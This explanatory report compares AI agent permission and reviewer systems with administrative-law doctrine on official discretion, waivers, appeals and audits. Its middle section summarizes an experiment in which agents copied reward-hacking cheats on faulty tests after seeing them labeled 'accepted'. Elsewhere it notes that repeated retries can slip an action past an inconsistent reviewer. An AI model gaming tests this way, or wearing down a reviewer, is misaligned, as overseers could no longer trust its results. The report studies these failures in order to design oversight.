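Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, US courts can set aside a federal agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading example is the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. In 1981 it canceled the requirement. Carmakers planned to rely almost entirely on automatic belts, most of which people could detach, so the agency doubted that the rule would improve safety much.

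The U.S. Supreme Court held that the cancellation was arbitrary because the agency hadn't adequately justified it. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have explained why it was dropping airbags, which the canceled standard had explicitly approved. But Rehnquist and three other justices did not think the agency's view of detachable belts was arbitrary. Even judges who apply the same test to the same record can disagree about whether an explanation is good enough.

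Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, quotes the ruling's test, which requires an agency to examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation that connects the facts to its choice. The agency doesn't have to persuade the judges that the choice was wise. Bolinder (2026) stresses that courts must first decide whether Congress gave the agency the authority to act at all.

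That order makes sense for agents too. Suppose the agent explains convincingly that nobody has touched the remote branches for a year. This might be a good reason to delete them, but it doesn't show that the user authorized the deletion.

The legal test differs from checking whether like requests get like answers. A user who clicks "allow" without recording a reason would fail the *State Farm* test every time, even if every click was correct and consistent. A reviewer who decided two like requests in opposite ways might pass by giving a plausible explanation for each, unless someone compared them. Davis wanted both reasons and consistency. Remington, describing Davis's approach, says that unexplained differences in treatment are unjust.

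### Granting a permission and using one

An agent's work involves two kinds of discretion. Someone decides whether to grant a permission, and the agent then decides how to use it. Officials can exercise either kind. A parole board decides whether to release a prisoner, much as a reviewer decides whether to grant an agent's request. The road safety agency was using a power that Congress had given it, so its position was closer to the agent's.

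| Who decides | What they decide | Closest human counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | Whether an agent may act on the user's own files | An owner instructing an employee |
| Administrator | What agents may do on the company's systems | An official making policy for other people |
| Model reviewer | Whether one proposed action may run | An official ruling on an application |
| Agent | How to use the access it has | An employee, or a government agency acting under a statute |

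*State Farm* is therefore a better model for judging the agent than for judging the reviewer, whose role is closer to the court's. But a court normally reviews a decision after the agency makes it and relies on the agency's stated reasons. Anthropic's reviewer decides before the action runs and never sees the agent's prose.

The law of agency covers employees and others who act on someone's behalf. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies it to AI. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't specify which website to use, what to sell or how to market it, so the agent has to exercise discretion.

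Agency law has rules for such gaps. According to the standard American summary, people acting for someone else must stay within their authority, which includes steps "necessary or incidental" to the goal. They must interpret instructions reasonably, in light of what the other person wants, and sometimes they must ask. In the branch case, listing the branches on the server is clearly incidental to cleaning them up. Deleting them might be the purpose of the request or well outside it, and a sensible employee would ask before deleting anything that nobody could restore.

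A human agent's duty of loyalty covers much of what instructions leave out. Kolt explains that without it, people would need to give far more detailed instructions to keep others from exploiting the gaps. Users of AI agents can't count on that protection, because turning the duty into software is an unsolved problem. The limits they write therefore matter more than an employer's would.

The same legal summary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so AI agents aren't agents in the legal sense. Kolt uses agency law only to analyze the problem. He quotes a sharper objection from the legal scholar Simon Chesterman. An employer or client generally isn't liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority, so in the worst cases of overreach, agency law would presume that the AI system itself was responsible.

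In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks to the law on government agencies. Agencies often know more than the legislators and judges who oversee them, and they may drift from their original purpose. When Congress delegates a power to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide how the agency uses it, and it must be especially explicit on questions of major importance. Auto mode similarly requires the user's explicit intent to clear a soft block.

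Caputo writes about delegating governance tasks to AI, such as setting the risk levels that trigger a safety evaluation. He calls his analysis preliminary and acknowledges that administrative law doesn't fit many of the problems AI raises. Whether administrative law fits agent permissions depends on several practical differences between officials and agents.

### Speed, and whether anyone can undo the decision

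Officials were making large numbers of decisions before AI agents existed. Davis thought that the police made far more discretionary decisions about individuals than any other administrators. He also noted that computers already did most of the work on Social Security claims for old age and survivors' benefits, leaving staff to settle the few disputed claims. Codex's sandbox and reviewer divide the work in a similar way.

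The larger difference is speed. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes a recent revision of the US air quality standard for fine particles, in which the agency took three years to change one number and had to process 700,000 comments. An agent can propose dozens of actions in a few minutes. Kolt warns that the usual ways of monitoring people may not work on agents that operate at such speed and scale.

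Slow court review is also more tolerable when a decision can be reversed. After the *State Farm* ruling in June 1983, the road safety agency reconsidered and adopted a new requirement, whose four-year phase-in began in September 1986, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. People may have died because of the delay, but the agency could still restore the rule. An agent can delete a database in seconds, and a court order can't restore data that nobody has copied.

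Agent permissions can rely much more on prevention than the law of official discretion does, because a program can hold every tool call until a reviewer has checked it, while no supervisor can check each of a police officer's choices in advance.

### Who pays for a mistake?

Officials often don't answer personally for their decisions, so personal accountability doesn't always distinguish them from models. *A Fresh Look at Agency "Discretion"* notes that US officials may be absolutely immune from lawsuits over their discretionary duties, and that people can't sue the government for exercising some kinds of discretion.

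Careers are a more realistic incentive. An official who makes a notorious mistake can lose a promotion or a job. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the leaders of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. But the fear of losing a job can also encourage officials to refuse anything risky or to please whoever can fire them.

A model has no salary or reputation to protect. Kolt cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who argue that robots don't necessarily care about money and will pursue whatever goal their programmers give them. Developers could try to build in self-interest, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver points out that an agent that cared about its own resources would have the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent.

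The people around the model do have incentives. A vendor could lose customers if its reviewer interrupts them too often, and could lose their trust after a disaster. Users may have the most at stake, as Crane did when PocketOS's bookings disappeared. But Wu and colleagues' survey of developers suggested that high stakes don't guarantee careful review.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Administrative law depends on explanations, and Caputo notes that agencies must give their true reasons for acting rather than plausible ones invented afterward. Courts need this rule because people rationalize too, and an official's false explanation can be hard to detect.

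Caputo suggests that AI might eventually do better. Researchers can, in principle, read a model's written reasoning and examine its internal workings, which they can't do with officials. But the explanations available to users today are weak evidence, as with the Replit agent's claim that it had panicked.

Model reviewers often give little explanation anyway, and people who click "allow" give none.

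Testing can partly make up for this. If tests show that a reviewing model's decision depends on a branch's name but not on whether a colleague's unfinished work is present, the model has a serious fault, however sensible its explanation sounds.

### The people whom nobody asks

When a US agency makes a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal and consider public comments. When it decides an individual's case, that person may have a right to a hearing. Caputo's reasons for involving the public are that it makes the decision more legitimate and that the people affected may know something the agency doesn't.

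The second reason applies strongly to agents. In the branch case, the colleague may be the only person who knows that "old-search" contains a week of unfinished work, but the permission prompt goes to the user, and the model reviewer doesn't consult the colleague either.

Many permissions affect only the person who grants them, and personal preference is reason enough to grant them. An official can't rely on preference, because the power isn't the official's own. Granting a permission therefore becomes more like exercising official discretion as the agent's actions affect other people more. A single request can involve both the user's own interests and those of others. Access to a user's inbox, for instance, includes access to messages that other people wrote in confidence.

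### Discretion moves to the designers

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers had changed large public offices. In a street-level bureaucracy, a caseworker meets an applicant and judges the case. In a screen-level one, the caseworker enters the facts into a computer, which narrows the caseworker's choices. In a system-level one, software decides nearly all cases, as it had come to do for Dutch student grants and traffic fines.

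Front-line staff then have little discretion left, but whoever turns the law into software still has to interpret it. Suppose a grant depends on whether a student lives with their parents. A programmer or policy specialist has to choose how the system treats a student who goes home every weekend, and that choice decides thousands of cases. Bovens and Zouridis were concerned that such choices might not be subject to the controls that lawmakers had designed for caseworkers.

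Vendors gain similar discretion when they write a reviewer's default rules. By listing "deleting remote branches" among auto mode's soft blocks, Anthropic shaped decisions in projects it has never seen. But the Dutch software applied fixed rules, whereas a model reviewer still has to judge whether a user's words amount to consent, so much discretion remains at the point of decision.

The designers can also change the decisions without changing the rules, because a new reviewing model may interpret the same text differently. Caputo proposes requiring a new public process when a government agency updates an AI system enough to change the rule the system effectively applies.

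Abiri (2026) explains in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that good performance may not be enough, because people also want to know who gave a company the right to make the rules and whether they can challenge a decision. He argues that AI companies increasingly set rules that affect the public, though the people who live under those rules had no part in writing them. His main examples are social media and search, where a few companies influence what the public can see. The objection is stronger for a colleague whose branch depends on auto mode than for a programmer who can turn it off.

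### Scattered errors and shared errors

Because human officials judge cases differently, they don't all make the same mistakes. The huge differences between asylum judges, for example, are unfair to applicants, but they also keep any one judge's blind spot from affecting every case. A widely used reviewer model can repeat the same mistake everywhere it is used.

If 1,000 users each get one request of the same dangerous kind, and each independently has a 50% chance of approving it, about 500 will approve, and the total will almost always fall between 450 and 550. If a single model instead reviews all 1,000 requests, has a 50% chance of failing to recognize this kind of danger, and always gives the same answer, it will approve either none of them or all 1,000. The average is 500 in both cases, but the worst likely outcome is about twice as bad with the model.

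The shared error may also take longer to notice. The people would produce roughly 500 refusals, which would signal that something was wrong, while the blind model would produce none. An attacker who found the blind spot could exploit it wherever the model runs. Real reviewers fall between these extremes, because models sometimes change their answers and users work with different products and settings.

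However, an inconsistent reviewer may eventually allow a forbidden action if the agent keeps proposing it, whereas a perfectly consistent one would give the same answer every time. If a reviewer wrongly allows the action one time in ten, at random, an agent that proposes it three times has a 27% chance of getting through (1 − 0.9³). Auto mode's pause after three consecutive blocks is useful because it limits these repeated attempts.

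Shared errors can be easier to repair. Caputo observes that once people find a fault in an algorithm, they can often correct it in ways that wouldn't work on a person. A single update can protect every user, whereas retraining a thousand officials takes years and may not work. But finding a fault doesn't guarantee a fix, as Anthropic learned when it tried to stop its reviewer from mistaking related remarks for consent.

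Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Davis preferred a jury of twelve to a jury of one because jurors "check each other's weaknesses". Reiss replied that he knew of no research confirming this. Even if Davis was right about people, asking the same model twelve times would mostly smooth out its random variation, and all twelve answers could still contain the same misunderstanding.

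### When agents copied an accepted cheat

Errors can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using the model gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report the problem if they couldn't finish. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

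Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed its label. Agents copied it 96% of the time when the record showed it as accepted, and 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the refused cheats still gave other agents a working example to copy, and 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat also cheated.

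Warnings helped most when they came early. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat about a cheat that had no label, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning was about an accepted cheat.

Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission. Many agents cited acceptance in their written reasoning, but Vaid gives more weight to the experiments with labels because written reasoning can omit the real cause. Agents could also learn from the record how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass, which would explain why most of them copied even a cheat labeled as rejected.

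These results matter for exceptions because an approval given to one agent can end up in a record that other agents read. Suppose an administrator lets one agent delete branches during a migration, and the entry in the shared log reads only "deletion approved". Another agent might treat the entry as permission to delete branches in general. Vaid didn't test this, because nobody in the experiments granted an exception for a good reason. An automatic check accepted forbidden code, and in most experiments Vaid had planted the first cheat.

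Agents might follow a real exception more readily, since it comes from someone with authority. But they might copy it less if the log stated the reason and the limits. To test this directly, researchers could show agents an exception with a stated reason, then give them a task where the reason doesn't apply.

There are other reasons not to assume that exceptions would spread everywhere. Every task was a programming problem of the same type. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude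 model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### The case against the analogy

Comparing agents with officials can make agents look harder to control than they are, because a company can restrict an agent more precisely than society can restrict an official. A company can give an agent a login that can't delete branches, but society can't give a police officer a badge that stops working when the officer misuses it. Davis's successors have had to rely on hearings, written reasons and appeals partly because they couldn't restrict officials this way. Someone who starts from their work may spend too much effort improving the agent's decisions and too little removing its dangerous access.

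The analogy could also lead designers to add procedures where they do little good. Caputo argues that courts began reviewing agencies' procedures because they couldn't easily judge the substance of technical decisions, and that the accumulated procedures made government slower and harder to understand. A vendor, however, can measure a reviewer's mistakes directly by running it on thousands of cases with known answers. Asking users to write a reason for every approval would create a record, but many would probably type the same few words each time.

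Most permission requests also don't involve power over people who can't refuse it, which is what makes official discretion worrying. For example, a programmer who lets an agent run tests on a personal laptop isn't exercising power over anyone.

These objections are persuasive for routine work on a user's own files, but weaker for an administrator whose company keeps everyone's code on one server. Some agents there will need to delete things, so a login with limited permissions can't settle every case, and a test of past requests may not cover the next unusual request. The developers also can't easily move their work elsewhere. If one team's agent gets permission to delete branches and another's doesn't, the second team will want to know why, much as the students in Madison did.

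## Which procedural safeguards have been proposed, and what supports them?

Governments and legal scholars have proposed many procedures to keep exceptions from becoming arbitrary, and at least seven could apply to AI agents. Most were designed for offices that make far fewer decisions than an agent's reviewers do. The organizations that recommend them for AI rarely provide test results, so most of the evidence that bears on agents comes from studies of other subjects.

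| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Evidence from agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published criteria | Reviewers apply different private standards | Writing and updating them | Indirect |
| Written reasons | Nobody can check why a reviewer said yes | Time spent on each decision | None offered |
| Record of requester and approver | Nobody can tell who authorized an action | Storing and searching large logs | None offered |
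| Second approver | One reviewer makes a mistake | Delay, and more wrongful refusals | Indirect and mixed |
| Periodic review | Permissions outlast the need for them | Finding out what people still use | None offered |
| Appeal against refusal | A reviewer blocks acceptable work | Time, and pressure to give in | Indirect |
| Random audit | Wrong approvals go unnoticed | Expert time, after the action has run | None offered |

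### Two models for granting exceptions

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advises federal agencies on procedure. Its Recommendation 2017-7, *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), covers cases where an agency excuses someone from a legal requirement in advance. ACUS recommends that agencies set standards for these waivers, treat similar applicants alike unless there are extenuating circumstances, state how long each waiver lasts, and explain it in writing.

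The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) also suggests letting applicants show that they can achieve a rule's purpose in another way. For example, if a rule bars agents from deleting shared branches in order to protect colleagues' work, a developer who wants an exception could first copy the branches to a backup server. ACUS also says that an agency that keeps granting the same waiver should consider changing the rule.

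The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) can only make recommendations, but the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out a stricter, binding process in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memo requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an independently reviewed impact assessment, human oversight and a chance to appeal.

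An agency's chief AI officer can waive one of these safeguards only after a written assessment of the particular system finds that complying would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision. The agency must send OMB the justification and evidence within 30 days, and must also publish a summary. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and reassess it if conditions change significantly, and may revoke it at any time.

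That would be far too much work for a single tool call, but it would suit a lasting exception, such as letting an agent write to a live customer database.

### How agencies have used their waivers

M-25-21 still applied in the autumn of 2026. The government's personnel office relied on it in an August memo about hiring, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) cited it in a directive that took effect in September. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the safeguards in place or stop using the AI.

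Waivers seem to be rare. When the deadline passed, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Most agencies' public lists of AI uses didn't mention waivers, and a few listed them as an option without using one. The only active waiver FedScoop described was the Department of Energy's, which exempted a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so the tool apparently didn't need a waiver.

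OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to report their waivers, but FedScoop gave no government-wide total of waivers. For scale, FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counted about 3,600 reported uses of AI, though many were still pilots or plans and only some were high-impact.

Agencies can avoid the safeguards without a waiver, so the low number doesn't necessarily indicate good compliance. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, hadn't published updated lists when FedScoop checked.

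Reclassifying a use can be reasonable. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, the August hiring memo says AI that summarizes job applications generally isn't high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying record before deciding. If officials just approve the AI's output, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. The classification therefore depends on whether people actually read what they approve, and the evidence on permission prompts gives little reason to assume they do.

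Companies that use agents can expect the same problem. A team that has to justify every exception could avoid the paperwork by writing an allow rule broad enough that it needs no exceptions. Anyone who counts exceptions should also track changes to the rules.

The DHS directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses of AI. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the officer must consult relevant officials, document the reasons and stay within the law and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that waivers can last indefinitely and require neither independent review by the privacy or civil rights office nor notice to Congress or the public.

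Waivers must follow government-wide policy, so M-25-21's yearly certification should still cover any waiver of M-25-21's own safeguards. But some of the department's bans, such as the one on improper large-scale surveillance, come from the directive itself, and Bowman's objection seems right for those. By contrast, the National Archives allows its officer to waive M-25-21's safeguards only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

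### Exceptions for vetted users

AI companies also make exceptions for particular people. Their models refuse some cybersecurity work because the same skills help defenders and attackers. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxes some of these restrictions for vetted users. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team. Users must still follow OpenAI's usage policies and may not steal data, create malware or test systems without authorization.

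Unlike a federal waiver, which covers one use of AI, this kind of exception covers whatever a trusted person does next. An identity check can show that someone is a real security tester, but not that the owner of a particular server agreed to a test, so the company still has to watch what vetted users do. Verification should at least make it harder for someone who loses access to return under another name.

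Losing access could also harm an honest tester who depends on it for work. Caputo raises a similar issue about computing power. He notes that government agencies must follow procedural rules when they distribute essential benefits, and suggests that AI users might someday need enforceable rights against companies that limit or withdraw their access.

### What governments advise and require

On May 1, 2026, six cyber agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They advise organizations to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now, with no more access than each task needs. They also say a person should approve any high-impact action before an agent carries it out, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should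 decide which actions are high-impact.

The agencies also warn about systems that check permissions only once, at startup, because an attacker who later takes over part of such a system can keep using the old "allow" decision. They recommend checking authorization at every request instead.

The guidance illustrates risks with invented scenarios and gives no measurements of how well its controls work. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* counts over 100 recommendations in the guidance's 30 pages, and a small company would struggle to follow them all. A sensible place to start would be the guidance's advice to match safeguards to an action's likely impact and reversibility.

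This advice is voluntary, but Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will be binding. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or policing. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while an ordinary coding agent normally would not. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its output and stop it.

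Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each action in advance. This matters for agents because someone with a stop button is unlikely to press it in time to prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

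These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. There is therefore no record yet of how well they work.

### Published criteria and written reasons

Abiri proposes that AI companies publish their rules and a log of every change. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish much of what their reviewers follow. The log would also need to record when a company replaces the reviewing model.

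The two perfect scores in Jing and colleagues' tests suggest that clear criteria help model reviewers, but the study didn't test whether publishing the criteria makes a difference. Publishing them can also help attackers look for gaps in the rules.

ACUS suggests providing written explanations of representative decisions to show which kinds of requests are likely to succeed. For agents, a company could publish a few borderline cases, such as "clean up old branches", with the right answer for each. This takes little effort, and people could use the same cases to test a reviewer.

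Reasons for individual decisions take more work to provide. Abiri suggests short, plain-language letters for decisions with significant consequences, and general principles where explaining every decision isn't feasible. He relies on research showing that people accept even unfavorable decisions more readily when an authority explains them. That research doesn't show that explanations make decisions more accurate, and a persuasive letter could lead people to accept a bad one.

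A written reason is most useful when it contains facts that someone can check. "Needed for the project" is almost useless, but from "Delete branches already merged, for the server move, until Friday" a later reviewer can tell which branches the exception covered and when it should have ended. An administrator could write such a reason once for an exception that covers hundreds of tool calls.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* calls for transparent reasoning logs that people can audit. Such logs may help an investigator find where a task went wrong, but an auditor should treat the model's explanations with caution and check them against the tool calls.

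### A record of who asked and who approved

When several agents share a task, it can be hard to tell who authorized the result. The six cyber agencies describe a payment that goes wrong after planning, retrieval and execution agents have each made part of the decision, and the logs are fragmented. They recommend recording the chain of grants so that an investigator can trace each agent's authority back to its source. They also advise preventing agents from writing to the logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

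Many companies don't have such records. In October 2026 Illumio, a security vendor, released a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. About 70% let AI take actions that would have required a person's approval a year earlier.

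Illumio sells products that restrict what systems can reach, so it benefits when companies worry about this. The two answers are also compatible, because a company can see most of what its agents do without recording every action. Still, the 49% figure is probably not an underestimate, since managers have little reason to understate their own controls.

The person who clicked "allow" isn't necessarily the one who should answer for the outcome. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio executive, argues that the business leader who approved the use of the agent should be responsible for its results, and the head of security for the limits on it. Naming someone responsible takes almost no effort, but reviewing the logs takes more, because agents produce huge amounts of repetitive text. The cyber agencies warn that this makes it hard to find what matters.

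### A second approver

The joint guidance recommends that multiple agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Amazon likewise began requiring peer review for changes to live systems after its December 2025 outage.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each misses 20% of dangerous requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% will get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same requests, the second reviewer won't catch any that the first missed.

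In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only 6 of the commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. Two copies of one model would probably share even more mistakes. Adding a second reviewer can also cause many wrongful refusals, as Jing and colleagues found when they paired two models.

A second approver is more likely to help when that person knows something the first doesn't. For the branch deletion, the best choice would be the colleague who wrote the branch, because they could immediately say whether it still mattered. A manager with no knowledge of the project would probably see the same command and approve it. That colleague may be on holiday, though, so this safeguard makes most sense for actions that are rare and hard to undo.

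### Periodic review

Nandakumara says that companies often plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Periodic review sets a date for reconsidering the agent's permissions. M-25-21 requires yearly certification of each waiver, and the joint guidance recommends regular audits of changes to an agent's identity and privileges.

Agents can change a lot in a year. Claude Code's auto mode went from a research preview to the default on three plans in less than five months. M-25-21's other trigger for review, a significant change in conditions, would suit agents better than an annual schedule. A company could review its exceptions whenever the vendor replaces the reviewing model or an agent gains access to a new system.

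Most of the effort goes into working out which permissions people still need. Software could reduce it by listing the rules that no tool call has used for three months. Removing those rules would disrupt little, although some might cover rare but important jobs, such as restoring a backup. Expiry dates remove some unneeded permissions automatically, but they lead to more renewal requests.

In their reviews, administrators could also follow ACUS's advice to change a rule that needs constant exceptions. If they approve the same narrow request every week, a standing permission would save time. But they should first check a sample of those approvals, in case people have stopped reading the requests.

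### Appeal against refusal

M-25-21 says people affected by high-impact AI decisions should have a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. Agencies can use their existing appeals processes. In April 2026, the State Department's updated list gave no information about an appeals process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

Many of the actions that auto mode blocks are probably harmless, so some refusals are worth appealing. Claude Code and Codex both let the user retry a blocked action.

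These retries are quick and easy, but they lack the impartial review that Abiri recommends, because the person who decides is usually the one who wants the work finished. That is fine when the block protects the user's own files, but if it protects someone else's, the appeal should go to the owner or an administrator. Abiri also wants a successful appeal to correct both the outcome and the rule, so that the next user doesn't have to make the same appeal.

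Appeals can't reveal wrongful approvals, a concern Davis raised about lenient officials. For example, if an agent is wrongly allowed to delete a colleague's branch, the colleague may not find out for weeks.

### Random audit

An audit can find wrongful approvals because it doesn't depend on complaints. An auditor picks past approvals at random and judges whether each was right given what the reviewer knew at the time. The cyber agencies recommend auditing that combines human review with automated log analysis. They also advise prioritizing incidents where a guardrail stopped an agent or a person refused an action. That is a good way to find attacks, but an auditor who looked only at those incidents would miss every wrongful approval.

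If 1% of approvals are wrong, it takes 299 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong approval, because the chance that all 299 are correct is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. At two minutes per check, this would take about ten hours.

| Share of approvals that are wrong | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed barely depends on the total number of approvals, so a large company needs hardly more than a small one. If all 299 checked approvals are correct, the company can be fairly confident that its error rate is below 1%, though it can't conclude that the rate is zero.

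The calculation assumes that the auditor recognizes every wrong approval. An auditor who notices only half of them needs 598 checks. One who notices 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, needs about 2,200. Auditors should do better than the testers because they can take their time and see what happened afterward, but they need to understand the commands. They also need complete records, because a company can't draw a fair sample of its agents' actions unless it can see all of them.

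A purely random sample also consists mostly of trivial approvals. Suppose an agent made 10,000 approved tool calls last month, of which 200 deleted something on a shared server. A random sample of 299 calls would include only about six of those deletions. The company would do better to check all 200 deletions, which would take less than seven hours, and draw a separate random sample from the other calls.
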